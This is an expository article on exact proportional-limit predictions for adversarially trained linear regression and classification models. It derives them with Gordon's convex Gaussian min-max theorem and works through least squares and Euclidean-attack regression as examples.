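# Exact high-dimensional predictions for adversarially trained linear models: Gordon's min-max theorem and the replica method

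## Adversarially trained linear models in high dimension

Adversarial training fits a predictive model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do little damage. Vulnerability to such changes became famous with image classifiers, where altering a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice can make an accurate classifier return the wrong label. The method, which goes back to work by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in 2015, replaces each training example with the worst version of it that an attacker could produce, and fits the model to that version.

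For a linear model, one line of algebra gives the worst-case perturbation of an input, whereas finding it for a neural network is a hard optimisation problem. Mathematicians can therefore calculate exactly what adversarial training does to linear models. When the data are Gaussian and the number of examples n grows in proportion to the number of features d, the trained model's error rates converge to fixed values determined by a few scalar equations.

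### The training objective

A linear model gives an input x with d features the score w·x, where w is a vector of d weights. In regression, the score is the prediction of a real-valued label y. In classification, y is +1 or −1 and the model predicts the sign of the score, so y(w·x), called the margin, is positive exactly when the prediction is right.

Empirical risk minimisation chooses w to minimise the average loss over the n training examples, usually with a penalty λr(w), the regulariser, that discourages large weights. The usual loss in regression is the square (y − w·x)². In classification it is a convex, non-increasing function g of the margin, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − margin). Robust empirical risk minimisation, the formal name for adversarial training, puts a maximum inside the average:

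minimise over w: (1/n) Σᵢ max{ loss(yᵢ, w·(xᵢ + δᵢ)) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε } + λr(w)

Here δᵢ is the perturbation of example i, and the attack budget ε is its maximum size in a stated norm. The attacker's budget at test time may differ from the one used in training. "Robust" here means robust to perturbed inputs, not robust to outliers in the training data, as in older statistical usage.

### Solving the inner maximum

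The perturbation δ enters the loss only through w·δ. The largest value of w·δ over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 is, by definition, the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖⋆. With a budget of ε, the attacker can therefore give w·δ any value from −ε‖w‖⋆ to ε‖w‖⋆, but none outside this range.

A non-increasing classification loss is largest where the margin is smallest. The attacker pushes the score against the label as far as the budget allows, and the worst-case loss is

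g( y(w·x) − ε‖w‖⋆ ).

Squared loss needs slightly more care, because the attacker may push the residual y − w·x either way. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, writes the Euclidean case as a maximum over a single number s between −1 and 1, with the score shifted by s·ε‖w‖, and notes that a convex loss reaches its maximum at an endpoint. The worse endpoint is the one that enlarges the residual, so the worst-case loss is

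( |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖⋆ )².

Three families of attack account for nearly all of the exact results.

| Attack | Constraint on δ | Dual norm of w | Worst δ in classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | length of δ at most ε | Euclidean length of w | −εy·w/‖w‖ |
| Maximum-coordinate | every entry of δ at most ε in size | sum of the absolute entries of w | −εy·sign(w) |
| Matrix-weighted | √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) at most ε | √(wᵀΣw) | −εy·Σw/√(wᵀΣw) |

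If w = (3, −4), the budget is 0.1 and an example has margin 1, a Euclidean attacker can lower the margin by 0.1 × 5, to 0.5. An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.1 can lower it by 0.1 × 7, to 0.3. An ℓp attack, which bounds (Σ|δⱼ|^p)^(1/p), can lower the margin by the budget times the dual norm of w. This dual norm is the ℓp* norm, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1. The Euclidean attack has p = p* = 2, and the maximum-coordinate attack has p = ∞ and p* = 1.

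The matrix-weighted attack comes from *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024), which defines the constraint with Σ⁻¹, so the attacker can move far in directions where Σ has a large eigenvalue. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack norm with Σ itself, but its limiting formulas use √(wᵀΣw) as the dual norm, which is correct only if the attack norm is defined with Σ⁻¹.

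Solving the inner maximum leaves a minimisation over w. This problem is convex when the regulariser is convex, because the loss is a convex, non-increasing function of the margin minus a multiple of a norm, which is concave in w. The result resembles regularisation by the dual norm, except that the norm appears inside the loss. Under the hinge loss, an example whose margin exceeds 1 + ε‖w‖⋆ therefore contributes nothing.

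### The teacher model

Exact predictions need a model of how the labels are generated, and the standard choice is the teacher model. The features of x follow a Gaussian distribution, and the label depends on the score that a fixed true vector w*, the teacher, assigns to x. In regression, y is the teacher's score plus independent noise. In classification, y is the sign of the teacher's score or, in the probit model, the sign of that score plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. The trained vector w succeeds to the extent that its direction matches that of w*.

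*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) studies both this model and a Gaussian mixture, in which the label is drawn first and the features are then distributed around +w* or −w*, depending on the label.

The Gaussian assumption is strong. In many learning problems without an attacker, other feature distributions with the same mean and covariance provably give the same limiting errors as Gaussian features, a property called universality. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues cite universality to support this assumption but do not prove it for adversarial training.

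### The proportional limit

In the proportional limit, the number of examples n and the number of features d both go to infinity while the sample ratio α = n/d stays fixed. Classical statistics fixes d and lets n grow. This describes a problem with ten thousand features and twenty thousand examples poorly, because the fitted vector converges to the minimiser of the expected loss and the error due to finite data disappears.

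For ordinary least squares with independent standard Gaussian features and label noise of variance σ², the average excess squared error on a new input is σ²d/(n − d − 1). This goes to zero as n grows with d fixed. If instead n = αd with α above 1, it tends to σ²/(α − 1) as d grows, so at α = 2 the error from estimating w is as large as the label noise. The error in each weight is small, but there are so many weights that the total does not vanish.

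A better estimator would not remove the effect. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) point out that when the entries of w* come from a continuous distribution, even the best possible estimator stays imperfectly aligned with w* at every finite α, with an error that decays only as 1/α. The effect of adversarial training can also vanish as α grows. For a model with a single type of feature, Tanner and colleagues prove that the standard and robust errors with and without adversarial training differ by at most a constant divided by α, once α is large. An analysis of only the abundant-data limit would therefore miss any effect of adversarial training on these errors.

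The proportional limit is tractable because randomness averages out. Different random training sets of the same large size give different vectors w but nearly the same error rates. The dimension need not be enormous for this. Tanner and colleagues find good agreement between the limiting formulas and simulations at d = 1000, and Taheri and colleagues find it at d = 200, averaging over 20 runs.

### How the budget must scale with dimension

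The attack budget has to change with the dimension d, or the limit as d grows is trivial. It should scale so that the attack moves the score by an amount comparable to the score's spread.

Let the features have unit variance, let the entries of w and w* be of order one, and divide the score by √d, so that it reads w·x/√d. Its variance is then ‖w‖²/d, which is of order one. The solved inner maximum shows that an ℓp attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖⋆/√d. Since ‖w‖⋆ is the p*-th root of a sum of d terms of order one, it grows as d^(1/p*), and the shift in the margin grows as

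ε · d^(1/p* − 1/2).

This quantity must stay bounded. For a Euclidean attack the exponent is zero and ε is a constant. For a maximum-coordinate attack the exponent is 1/2, so ε must shrink as 1/√d. An attack with ε of smaller order has no effect in the limit. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro remark that if ε is of larger order, the attacker can flip every label.

Budgets of this size are small compared with the input. At d = 10,000, an input has Euclidean length of about 100. A perturbation of length 0.5, or 0.5% of the input's length, shifts the score by half its standard deviation if the attacker aims it along w. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction typically shifts the score by about a hundredth as much. The attacker gains this factor of √d entirely from knowing w.

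Papers differ in how they normalise the features and the teacher, and their budgets look different as a result.

| Paper | Feature variance | Score | Length of w* | Attack | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taheri and colleagues | order 1 | w·x | 1 | maximum-coordinate | constant/√d |
| Taheri and colleagues | order 1 | w·x | 1 | Euclidean | constant |
| Tanner and colleagues | order 1 | w·x/√d | order √d | matrix-weighted | constant |
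| Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues | 1 | w·x/√d | order √d | ℓp | constant × d^(1/2 − 1/p*) |
| Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro | 1/d | w·x | √d | ℓp | constant × d^(−1/p*) |
| Sabelli | order 1 | w·x | order 1 | Euclidean | constant |

One can translate between rows by comparing the feature variances. Moving the factor 1/√d from the score to the weights does not change the attack. Moving it to the features divides every input and the attack budget by √d, so a budget of order d^(1/2 − 1/p*) becomes one of order d^(−1/p*).

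The entry for Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues follows from their reduced objective and differs from the assumption they print. The main text of their preprint (2024) requires ε√d/d^(1/p*) to stay bounded, while the appendix requires ε·d^(1/p*) to stay bounded. For a maximum-coordinate attack, these conditions would allow budgets of order √d and 1/d respectively, but the correct order is 1/√d. The appendix condition would suit features of variance 1/d, but the paper's features have variance 1. The journal version instead requires ε/(√d·d^(1/p*)) to stay bounded, which would allow a budget of order d^(3/2). These errors do not affect the limiting formulas, which contain only the rescaled budget ε·d^(1/p* − 1/2). Most papers use ε for this rescaled budget, and the formulas below do the same.

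### From three numbers to the error rates

In the limit, everything about w that matters for its errors comes down to a few scalars, called order parameters. For features of unit variance they are

- m = w·w*/d, the overlap with the teacher;
- q = ‖w‖²/d, the squared length;
- P = (Σⱼ|wⱼ|^p*)/d, the size in the dual norm.

The teacher's own squared length, ρ = ‖w*‖²/d, is part of the data model. In this notation the attack lowers the margin by εP^(1/p*).

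The error formulas follow from a short calculation with two Gaussian variables. Draw a fresh input x, independent of the training data. The trained model's score z = w·x/√d and the teacher's score have variances q and ρ and covariance m. Adding label noise raises the variance on the teacher's side to ρ + τ² and leaves the covariance alone. The correlation between z and the noisy teacher score, whose sign is the label, is therefore

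c = m/√((ρ + τ²)q).

The standard error is the probability that these two Gaussians have opposite signs. Picture them as the projections of a single random point in the plane onto two directions separated by the angle arccos(c). The signs disagree when the point falls into one of two opposite wedges, each with that same angle, and so

standard error = arccos(c)/π.

An attack adds to the errors those inputs that the model classified correctly with too little to spare, that is, with a margin between 0 and εP^(1/p*). In units of the score's standard deviation √q, the upper limit is κ = εP^(1/p*)/√q. Fix z at ν√q for a positive ν. The noisy teacher score then has a conditional mean proportional to cν and a conditional standard deviation proportional to √(1 − c²), and the probability that it agrees in sign with z is Φ(cν/√(1 − c²)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Integrating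 over ν and doubling to include negative z gives

boundary error = 2 ∫₀^κ Φ( cν/√(1 − c²) ) φ(ν) dν,

with φ the standard normal density. This is the formula that Tanner and colleagues and Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues state in terms of the complementary error function. The robust error is the sum of the standard and boundary errors, because an input that the model already gets wrong stays wrong when the attacker does nothing.

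At c = 0.8 and κ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.205, the boundary error 0.240 and the robust error 0.444. Raising c to 0.9 at the same κ lowers the standard error to 0.144 but raises the boundary error to 0.263, because the model now correctly classifies more of the points near its boundary, which an attack can flip. (A remark by Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues reverses both directions; Tanner and colleagues state them correctly.) The robust error still falls, to 0.406, and at fixed κ it always falls as c rises. Accuracy and robustness can therefore truly conflict only if κ changes with w.

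For a Euclidean attack on features of equal variance, P equals q and κ equals ε for every w, so the vector best aligned with the teacher is also the most robust. Taheri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for this case by a different method. For a maximum-coordinate attack, κ is ε times the ratio of the average absolute weight to √q. This ratio is about 0.8 when the weights are Gaussian, but 0.1 when only one weight in a hundred is non-zero and the non-zero weights are equal in size. Making w sparse can therefore increase robustness while somewhat reducing alignment with the teacher.

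These formulas hold for any w that is independent of the test input, however it was obtained. Taheri and colleagues prove a lemma to this effect for arbitrary sequences of classifiers. If the features are correlated with covariance Σₓ, then m = wᵀΣₓw*/d and q = wᵀΣₓw/d. For a matrix-weighted attack, P = wᵀΣw/d and p* = 2. If the test attack uses a different matrix from the training attack, the boundary error depends on the corresponding quantity for the test matrix instead of P.

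The robust error is measured against the clean input's label, even if the perturbation moves x across the teacher's boundary. The teacher itself, with c = 1 and no label noise, therefore has a robust error of 0.383 at κ = 0.5. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro argue that errors from such crossings are not failures of the model, and define a separate error that counts only perturbations that leave the teacher's score unchanged.

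Regression has no boundary, and the formulas are simpler. With the label equal to w*·x/√d plus noise of variance σ², the residual on a fresh input is Gaussian with variance s² = ρ + σ² − 2m + q, which is the standard error. An attack adds εP^(1/p*) to its absolute value, and averaging the square gives

robust error = s² + 2√(2/π)·s·εP^(1/p*) + ε²P^(2/p*).

### The proximal operator and the Moreau envelope

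What remains is to find m, q and P for the trained vector without solving a problem in d dimensions. Gordon's min-max theorem and the replica method of statistical physics both do this, and both lead to equations built from two operations on convex functions. For a convex function f, a point ω and a positive number V, consider the minimisation over x of

f(x) + (x − ω)²/(2V).

The proximal operator returns the minimising x, a compromise between making f small and staying near ω. For f(x) = |x|, it moves ω towards zero by V, or to zero if ω is closer than that. With V = 1, it sends 3 to 2 and 0.4 to 0. The Moreau envelope returns the minimum value. For the hinge loss max(0, 1 − x) with V = 1, the envelope is 0 at ω = 1, 0.125 at ω = 0.5 and 2.5 at ω = −2, where the loss is 0, 0.5 and 3. The envelope never exceeds the loss and replaces its kink at 1 with a smooth curve. Its derivative at ω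 is (ω − x)/V, where x is the proximal point.

Proximal operators enter the theory because they describe how fitting changes the score of a single example. On a fresh input, the score is Gaussian, with variance q and covariance m with the teacher's score. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues show that, in the high-dimensional limit, the score on a training input behaves like the proximal operator of the loss applied to such a Gaussian variable. Training moves the score towards a lower loss, and V measures how far one example can move it. The individual weights follow a similar law, with the regulariser in place of the loss.

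An attack makes only two changes to this machinery. For an example with label +1, it turns the loss g(x) into g(x − t), where t = εP^(1/p*), so the envelope of the shifted loss at ω is the envelope of the original loss at ω − t. It also adds a multiple of Σⱼ|wⱼ|^p* to the regulariser, and the equations determine its coefficient.

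## Gordon's min-max theorem and how it applies to robust training

The trained vector w minimises a random function of d variables that depends on the data through an n × d matrix of Gaussian numbers. Gordon's min-max theorem replaces the matrix with two Gaussian vectors, one with n entries and one with d. With n = 20,000 examples and d = 10,000 features, this replaces 200 million random numbers with 30,000, and the new problem is simple enough to reduce by hand to a problem in a few scalar variables.

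### Gordon's comparison inequality

In 1985 the mathematician Yehoram Gordon compared two tables of Gaussian variables, Xᵢⱼ and Yᵢⱼ, all with mean zero. Suppose that

- Xᵢⱼ and Yᵢⱼ have the same variance for every i and j;
- within each row, the covariances in Y are no larger than those in X;
- between different rows, the covariances in Y are no smaller than those in X.

Then, for every number b,

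P( minᵢ maxⱼ Yᵢⱼ ≥ b ) ≥ P( minᵢ maxⱼ Xᵢⱼ ≥ b ).

The larger of two independent standard Gaussians averages 0.56, while the larger of two identical ones averages 0. Weaker correlation within a row therefore raises the row's maximum. Correlation has the opposite effect on a minimum, so stronger correlation between rows raises the smallest of the row maxima. The inequality still holds when constants are added to the entries, provided that corresponding entries in the two tables get the same constant.

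Gordon's original proof is complicated, but *The value of random zero-sum games* (2026) points out that the result follows directly from an inequality Kahane published in 1986. The idea behind such inequalities is to deform one table continuously into the other and check that every change in the covariances moves the probability in the same direction.

### The convex Gaussian min-max theorem

Let G be an n × d matrix of independent standard Gaussians. Let ξ and h be independent standard Gaussian vectors with n and d entries. (Most papers write g for ξ, but here g is the loss.) The primary problem is

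Φ = min over w in S_w, max over u in S_u, of uᵀGw + ψ(w, u),

where S_w and S_u are sets of allowed vectors and ψ is a continuous function that does not depend on G. The auxiliary problem keeps the sets and ψ but replaces the matrix term:

φ = min over w in S_w, max over u in S_u, of ‖w‖ ξ·u + ‖u‖ h·w + ψ(w, u).

If S_w and S_u are compact, that is, closed and bounded, a lower-tail bound holds for every number b:

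P(Φ < b) ≤ 2 P(φ ≤ b).

If in addition both sets are convex and ψ is convex in w and concave in u, there is also an upper-tail bound:

P(Φ > b) ≤ 2 P(φ ≥ b).

Gordon proved essentially the lower-tail bound in 1988, for u on the unit sphere and ψ depending on w alone. The upper-tail bound grew out of work by Mihailo Stojnic, who in 2013 combined Gordon's theorem with convex duality. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, turned the idea into the general statement above, the convex Gaussian min-max theorem or CGMT. (Their introduction prints the lower-tail bound a second time where the upper-tail bound should stand; the theorem and its proof are correct.)

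The two bounds hold at every n and d, not only in the limit. Together they show that if φ is close to some number with high probability, so is Φ. The auxiliary value φ concentrates because small changes in ξ and h change it only slightly. If R_w and R_u are the lengths of the longest vectors in the two sets, Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that Φ differs from the mean of φ by more than r with probability at most 4exp(−r²/(4R_w²R_u²)).

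The lower-tail bound is useful on its own. If ψ = 0 and w and u range over unit spheres, then Φ is the smallest singular value of G, the least factor by which G stretches a vector. In the auxiliary problem, the optimal u points along ξ and the optimal w points against h, so φ = ‖ξ‖ − ‖h‖ ≈ √n − √d. For n = 20,000 and d = 10,000, this is about 41.4, and the bound implies that the smallest singular value is below 36.4 with probability less than 1%. The upper-tail bound does not apply here because spheres are not convex, but the Bai–Yin law shows that √n − √d is the correct limit to leading order.

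### Why the theorem holds

Gordon's inequality requires equal variances. For fixed w and u, the matrix term uᵀGw has variance ‖w‖²‖u‖², while the auxiliary term has twice that. The remedy is to add γ‖w‖‖u‖ to the primary problem, where γ is one more independent standard Gaussian. Write

Y(w, u) = uᵀGw + γ‖w‖‖u‖ and X(w, u) = ‖w‖ ξ·u + ‖u‖ h·w.

For two pairs (w, u) and (w′, u′), the covariance in X minus the covariance in Y works out as

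( ‖w‖‖w′‖ − w·w′ )( u·u′ − ‖u‖‖u′‖ ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first factor is never negative and the second is never positive, so their product is never positive. It is zero when w = w′. If w indexes the rows of a table and u the columns, then X and Y have equal covariances within a row, and the covariances of Y between rows are at least as large as those of X. These are Gordon's conditions. The function ψ corresponds to the added constants.

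The inequality is stated for finite tables, but it extends to the continuous sets that w and u range over because those sets are compact, meaning closed and bounded. Every point in such a set lies close to some point in a finite net. ψ changes little between neighbouring points, and so does uᵀGw, because the largest singular value of G is only about √n + √d.

The last step is to remove γ. Half the time γ is negative, and the extra term then only lowers the value of the primary problem. So whenever Φ is below b, the modified value is also below b with probability at least one half, which gives the factor 2 in the lower-tail bound. No step so far has used convexity. *The sharp SAT/UNSAT phase transition in random ellipsoid fitting* (2026) applies the bound in this form, without assuming that the sets are convex.

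Convexity enters when one swaps the minimum and the maximum. If the payoff is convex in w and concave in u, a minimax theorem guarantees that

Φ = max over u, min over w, of uᵀGw + ψ(w, u).

Changing the sign turns this into a formula for −Φ as a minimum over u of a maximum over w. Since −G has the same distribution as G, the lower-tail bound applies to −Φ with the roles of w and u exchanged, and it limits the probability that Φ is large. The auxiliary problem in this bound is now a max-min, which never exceeds the corresponding min-max φ, so the bound stays valid when φ replaces it. The auxiliary problem need not be convex, and usually is not, since ‖w‖ ξ·u is concave in w when ξ·u is negative.

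Training problems usually let w range over the whole space, which is not compact, so before using the theorem one has to show that the minimiser lies in some large ball with high probability. This fails for the logistic loss with no regulariser and perfectly separable training data, because the loss keeps falling as w grows and no ball contains a minimiser.

### From the optimal value to the minimiser

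The CGMT compares optimal values, but the error rates depend on the minimiser. To infer the minimiser's properties from optimal values, Thrampoulidis and colleagues compare the training problem with a restricted version of itself.

Suppose φ converges to φ₀ and the length of the minimising w in the auxiliary problem converges to a₀. Let S be the set of allowed w whose length differs from a₀ by at least 0.1. Suppose also that restricting the auxiliary problem to S raises its value to at least φ₀ + Δ, for some fixed Δ > 0.

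The lower-tail bound holds even though S, which has a shell missing, is not convex. It shows that the primary problem restricted to S has, with high probability, a value of at least φ₀ + Δ/2. The upper-tail bound shows that the unrestricted problem has a value of at most φ₀ + Δ/4. The minimiser of the primary problem therefore cannot lie in S, so its length is within 0.1 of a₀. The same argument works for any other distance in place of 0.1, as long as there is a corresponding Δ > 0.

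Thrampoulidis and colleagues guarantee the gap by requiring the auxiliary objective to grow at least quadratically as the length of w moves away from the optimum. The argument also works for properties other than length. *Sharp convergence rate of the estimation error of LASSO* (2026) starts from a version that covers relatively open sets of vectors. For robust training, S contains the vectors whose m, q or P differs noticeably from the prediction.

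### Ordinary least squares by hand

Least squares without an attacker illustrates the whole method. Let the labels be y = Gw*/√d + e, where the rows of G are the inputs and the noise e has n independent Gaussian entries of variance σ². Let v = (w − w*)/√d be the error of w, and let a be its length. The excess squared error on a new input is then a².

The residual vector is e − Gv. Minimising its length is the same as minimising its square, and its length is the maximum of u·(e − Gv) over vectors u of length at most 1. After division by √d, least squares becomes

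min over v, max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1, of ( u·e − uᵀGv )/√d.

This is a primary problem in which ψ is linear. The sign of the matrix term does not matter, because G and −G have the same distribution. The auxiliary problem is

min over v, max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1, of ( u·(e + aξ) + ‖u‖ h·v )/√d.

The vector e + aξ has n independent entries of variance a² + σ², so its length is close to √n·√(a² + σ²). The best u points along it. The best v of length a points against h, whose length is close to √d, and this makes h·v about −a√d. If β is the length of u, what remains is

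β( √α·√(a² + σ²) − a ), to maximise over β between 0 and 1 and minimise over a.

For α above 1 the bracket is positive, so β = 1 and the problem is to minimise √α·√(a² + σ²) − a. Setting the derivative to zero gives αa² = a² + σ², and hence

a² = σ²/(α − 1).

With α = 2 and σ = 1, the squared error is 1. The expression for a² is the proportional limit of the textbook formula σ²d/(n − d − 1). The square of the minimum value, σ√(α − 1), should be the residual sum of squares divided by d, which matches the textbook expectation of σ²(n − d) for that sum.

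The gap that locates the minimiser can be seen at α = 2 and σ = 1, where the scalar function equals 1 at a = 1, but 1.011 at a = 0.8, 1.009 at a = 1.2 and 1.162 at a = 2. Below α = 1 the gap disappears. The bracket reaches zero at a² = ασ²/(1 − α) and is negative beyond it, so β = 0 and the value is zero for every larger a. This is expected, since infinitely many vectors fit the data perfectly when there are fewer examples than features. The theorem still predicts a training error of zero, but it no longer determines a unique value of a.

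A constraint on the weights changes only the step that minimizes h·v over the direction of v. *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* (Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2016) covers the case where w − w* must lie in a convex cone. The smallest possible h·v is then about −a√(Dd), where D, a number between 0 and 1, measures the size of the cone, and the squared error becomes σ²D/(α − D). If the weights must be non-negative and the true weights are all zero, D is 1/2, and the squared error at α = 2 and σ = 1 falls from 1 to 1/3.

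*Noisy Linear Inverse Problems Under Convex Constraints* (Han, 2022) treats general convex constraints. Its equation for the error a² means that the regression estimates the weights as accurately as if each weight were observed directly with Gaussian noise of variance (a² + σ²)/α. Without constraints, the best estimate is the observation itself, so a² = (a² + σ²)/α, which has the same solution as before. The error a² appears on both sides because errors in the other weights add noise to the estimate of each weight. The equations for robust training are self-consistent in the same way.

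### The recipe for robust training

For classification under an ℓp attack with rescaled budget ε, the training problem is to minimise

Σᵢ g( yᵢ w·xᵢ/√d − ε‖w‖⋆/d^(1/p*) ) + λr(w).

Six steps reduce it to scalar equations.

1. Expose the bilinear term by convex duality. A convex loss is the upper envelope of its tangent lines, so g(x) is the maximum over u of ux − g†(u), where g† is the convex conjugate of g. For the hinge loss, u runs from −1 to 0 and g†(u) = u. With one uᵢ for each example, the objective contains Σᵢ uᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ)/√d, which is linear in w and linear in u. No uᵢ is positive, because g never increases.

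2. Replace the dual norm by a scalar. The attack contributes the shift ε‖w‖⋆/d^(1/p*), which multiplies the uᵢ. Put a new variable t in its place, and require only that t be at least as large as the shift. This does not change the minimum, because a larger t can only raise the loss. The loss is now a convex function of a linear expression in w and t, and the constraint ε‖w‖⋆ ≤ t·d^(1/p*) describes a convex set. The problem is therefore convex in w and t jointly, and it remains concave in u.

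3. Split the data along and across w*. In the CGMT ψ must not depend on the Gaussian matrix, but the labels depend on the inputs. They do so only through the coordinate of xᵢ along w*, a standard Gaussian sᵢ. The rest of xᵢ is independent of the label. Splitting w into (m/ρ)w* and a perpendicular part w⊥ turns the score into (m/√ρ)sᵢ + w⊥·xᵢ/√d. The factor yᵢ in front of the second term has no effect, since changing the sign of an independent Gaussian vector does not change its distribution.

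4. Pass to the auxiliary problem. Let η = ‖w⊥‖/√d, so that q = η² + m²/ρ. The term Σᵢ uᵢ(w⊥·xᵢ)/√d becomes η ξ·u + ‖u‖ h·w⊥/√d. The variables m and t do not appear in the bilinear term, and the comparison of covariances works as before with them as extra minimisation variables.

5. Optimise over directions, so that only scalars remain. Example i now contributes uᵢωᵢ − g†(uᵢ), where ωᵢ = yᵢ(m/√ρ)sᵢ + ηξᵢ − t. The examples still interact through the length of u. A Lagrange multiplier V for the squared length separates them, and the maximum over u of uω − g†(u) − Vu²/2 is the Moreau envelope of g at ω with parameter V, the same V that measures how far one example can move its own score. On the side of the weights, multipliers for the length, the overlap with w* and the dual norm separate the coordinates in the same way, if the regulariser is a sum over coordinates. They produce a second Moreau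 envelope, that of the regulariser plus a multiple of |w|^p*. By the law of large numbers, the averages over examples and over weights tend to expectations.

6. Set the derivatives with respect to the scalars to zero. The resulting equations are the self-consistent equations. If they have a unique solution and the auxiliary value is strictly larger away from it, the m, q and P of the trained vector converge to that solution, and the error formulas apply.

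In the least-squares example, subtracting w* from w served the purpose of the third step because the noise was independent of the inputs. Such a split isn't always available. *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron* (Zhang and Li, 2026) solves several linear programs in turn on one random matrix. Conditioning on the solution of one program makes the matrix non-Gaussian for the next, but the paper shows that the matrix's conditional distribution stays close enough to Gaussian for the CGMT to apply in every round.

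### Why the variable t is cleaner than P

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues use a similar derivation but introduce P = ‖w‖⋆^p*/d directly, with an equality constraint and a multiplier P̂. The loss then contains g(margin − εP^(1/p*)). They minimise over P and use a minimax theorem to justify exchanging minima and maxima. To apply it, they describe the objective as concave in P and P̂, but the theorem would need convexity in P because P is a minimisation variable.

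Convexity in P does not hold in general. For example, under a Euclidean attack (p* = 2) with ε = 1, the hinge loss on an example with margin 0 is 1 + √P. This equals 1 at P = 0 and 3 at P = 4, so a convex function could be at most 2 at the midpoint, P = 2, but the loss there is about 2.41. Under a maximum-coordinate attack, p* = 1 and the shift is εP, which is linear in P, so this problem does not arise.

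In terms of t, the same loss is 1 + t, which is linear. One could also keep P, apply the CGMT at each fixed P, and minimise over the scalar P at the end. For fixed P, the problem in w is convex once the constraint ‖w‖⋆^p* ≤ dP replaces the equality. This approach also requires showing that the convergence is uniform in P.

Using t or P as the variable gives the same equations. At the optimum, t = εP^(1/p*), which is a smooth increasing function of P when P is positive, so the derivative with respect to t is zero exactly where the derivative with respect to P is zero. The recipe with t therefore produces the equations of Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, eight for each family of attacks they consider.

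## Linear regression under Euclidean attacks

Linear regression with independent features is the simplest setting where the recipe gives a complete answer. In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) applied it to squared loss, a Euclidean attack and standard Gaussian features. The label is w*·x/√d plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². (They omit the factor 1/√d and let the noise variance grow with d, which amounts to multiplying every label by √d and leaves ε unchanged.) The attack is the only regulariser.

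### The best possible trade-off

Let a be the length of (w − w*)/√d. The standard error is then s² = a² + σ². Under a Euclidean attack, the regression formula for the robust error, which Javanmard and colleagues call the adversarial risk, becomes

robust error = s² + 2√(2/π)·s·ε√q + ε²q.

The standard error favours w = w*, while the attack favours a short w. Among vectors of a given length, the one pointing along w* has the smallest s, and both errors increase with s. The best trade-offs are therefore shrunken copies of the true vector, w = c·w*. Both errors are convex in w, so minimising λ times the standard error plus the robust error, for each λ ≥ 0, finds all of them. The solution is c = 1/(1 + g), with

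g = (ε² + √(2/π)·εA) / (1 + λ + √(2/π)·ε/A) and A = s/√q.

The equation is implicit, because A depends on c.

With ε = 0.5 and equally strong signal and noise (ρ = σ = 1), the true vector has a standard error of 1 and a robust error of 2.05. Minimising the robust error alone (λ = 0) gives c = 0.517, which raises the standard error to 1.23 and lowers the robust error to 1.76. Most of this reduction is possible with a much smaller increase in standard error. At c = 0.75, the robust error is 1.82 and the standard error is 1.06, because the standard error is flat near c = 1 and slight shrinking barely raises it.

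No amount of data removes this conflict, since the calculation assumes that w* is known. The conflict arises because the length of w matters in regression, and it did not arise in classification with the same features and attack.

### From the training problem to five scalars

Write r for the vector of training residuals, e for the label noise and v for (w − w*)/√d. Up to a constant factor, adversarial training minimises

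(1/2d) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε√q)², where r = e − Gv.

A multiplier vector u enforces the constraint, and the primary problem becomes

min over v and r, max over u, of u·(Gv − e + r)/√d + (1/2d) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε√q)².

This is convex in v and r jointly and linear in u, as the CGMT requires. The auxiliary problem replaces u·Gv by a ξ·u + ‖u‖ h·v. If β is the length of u, the best direction for u leaves

(β/√d)‖r − ω‖ + (β/√d) h·v + (1/2d) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε√q)², with ω = e − aξ.

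The entries of ω are independent Gaussians of variance s², like residuals on fresh inputs.

The loss still couples the residuals to the length of w. Let M be the average of |rᵢ|. Expanding the square gives a term in r alone plus αεM√q + αε²q/2, and convex duality turns these last two terms into

max over γ ≥ 0 of γ√q − (γ − αεM)₊²/(2αε²),

where the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. The product γ√q is in turn the maximum of b·(v + w*/√d) over vectors b of length γ. Now v appears only linearly, in v·(b + βh/√d), and the best v of length a turns this into −a‖b + βh/√d‖.

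Two lengths remain, and both yield to the identity ‖x‖ = min over τ > 0 of ‖x‖²/(2τ) + τ/2. Applied to ‖b + βh/√d‖ with a parameter τ_h, it makes the best b point along w* − (aβ/τ_h)h. Since ‖h‖²/d tends to 1, the terms from the weights tend to

−a(β² + γ²)/(2τ_h) − aτ_h/2 + γ√(ρ + a²β²/τ_h²).

Applied to ‖r − ω‖/√d with a parameter τ_g, the identity separates the examples. With V = τ_g/β, each residual minimises (r − ω)²/(2V) + (|r| + ε√q)²/2, so it is the proximal operator of the worst-case loss at ω:

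- r = 0 if |ω| ≤ Vε√q;
- otherwise r has the sign of ω and size (|ω| − Vε√q)/(1 + V).

Write the cut-off Vε√q as τs, and let F(τ) = erf(τ/√2) be the probability that a standard Gaussian lies between −τ and τ. By the law of large numbers, the terms from the examples tend to

E = αs²/(2(1 + V)) + [αs²/(2V(1 + V))]·(F(τ) − kτ), with k = γ(1 + V)/(αεs),

where τ is the solution of

k = τ/V + τF(τ) + √(2/π)·exp(−τ²/2).

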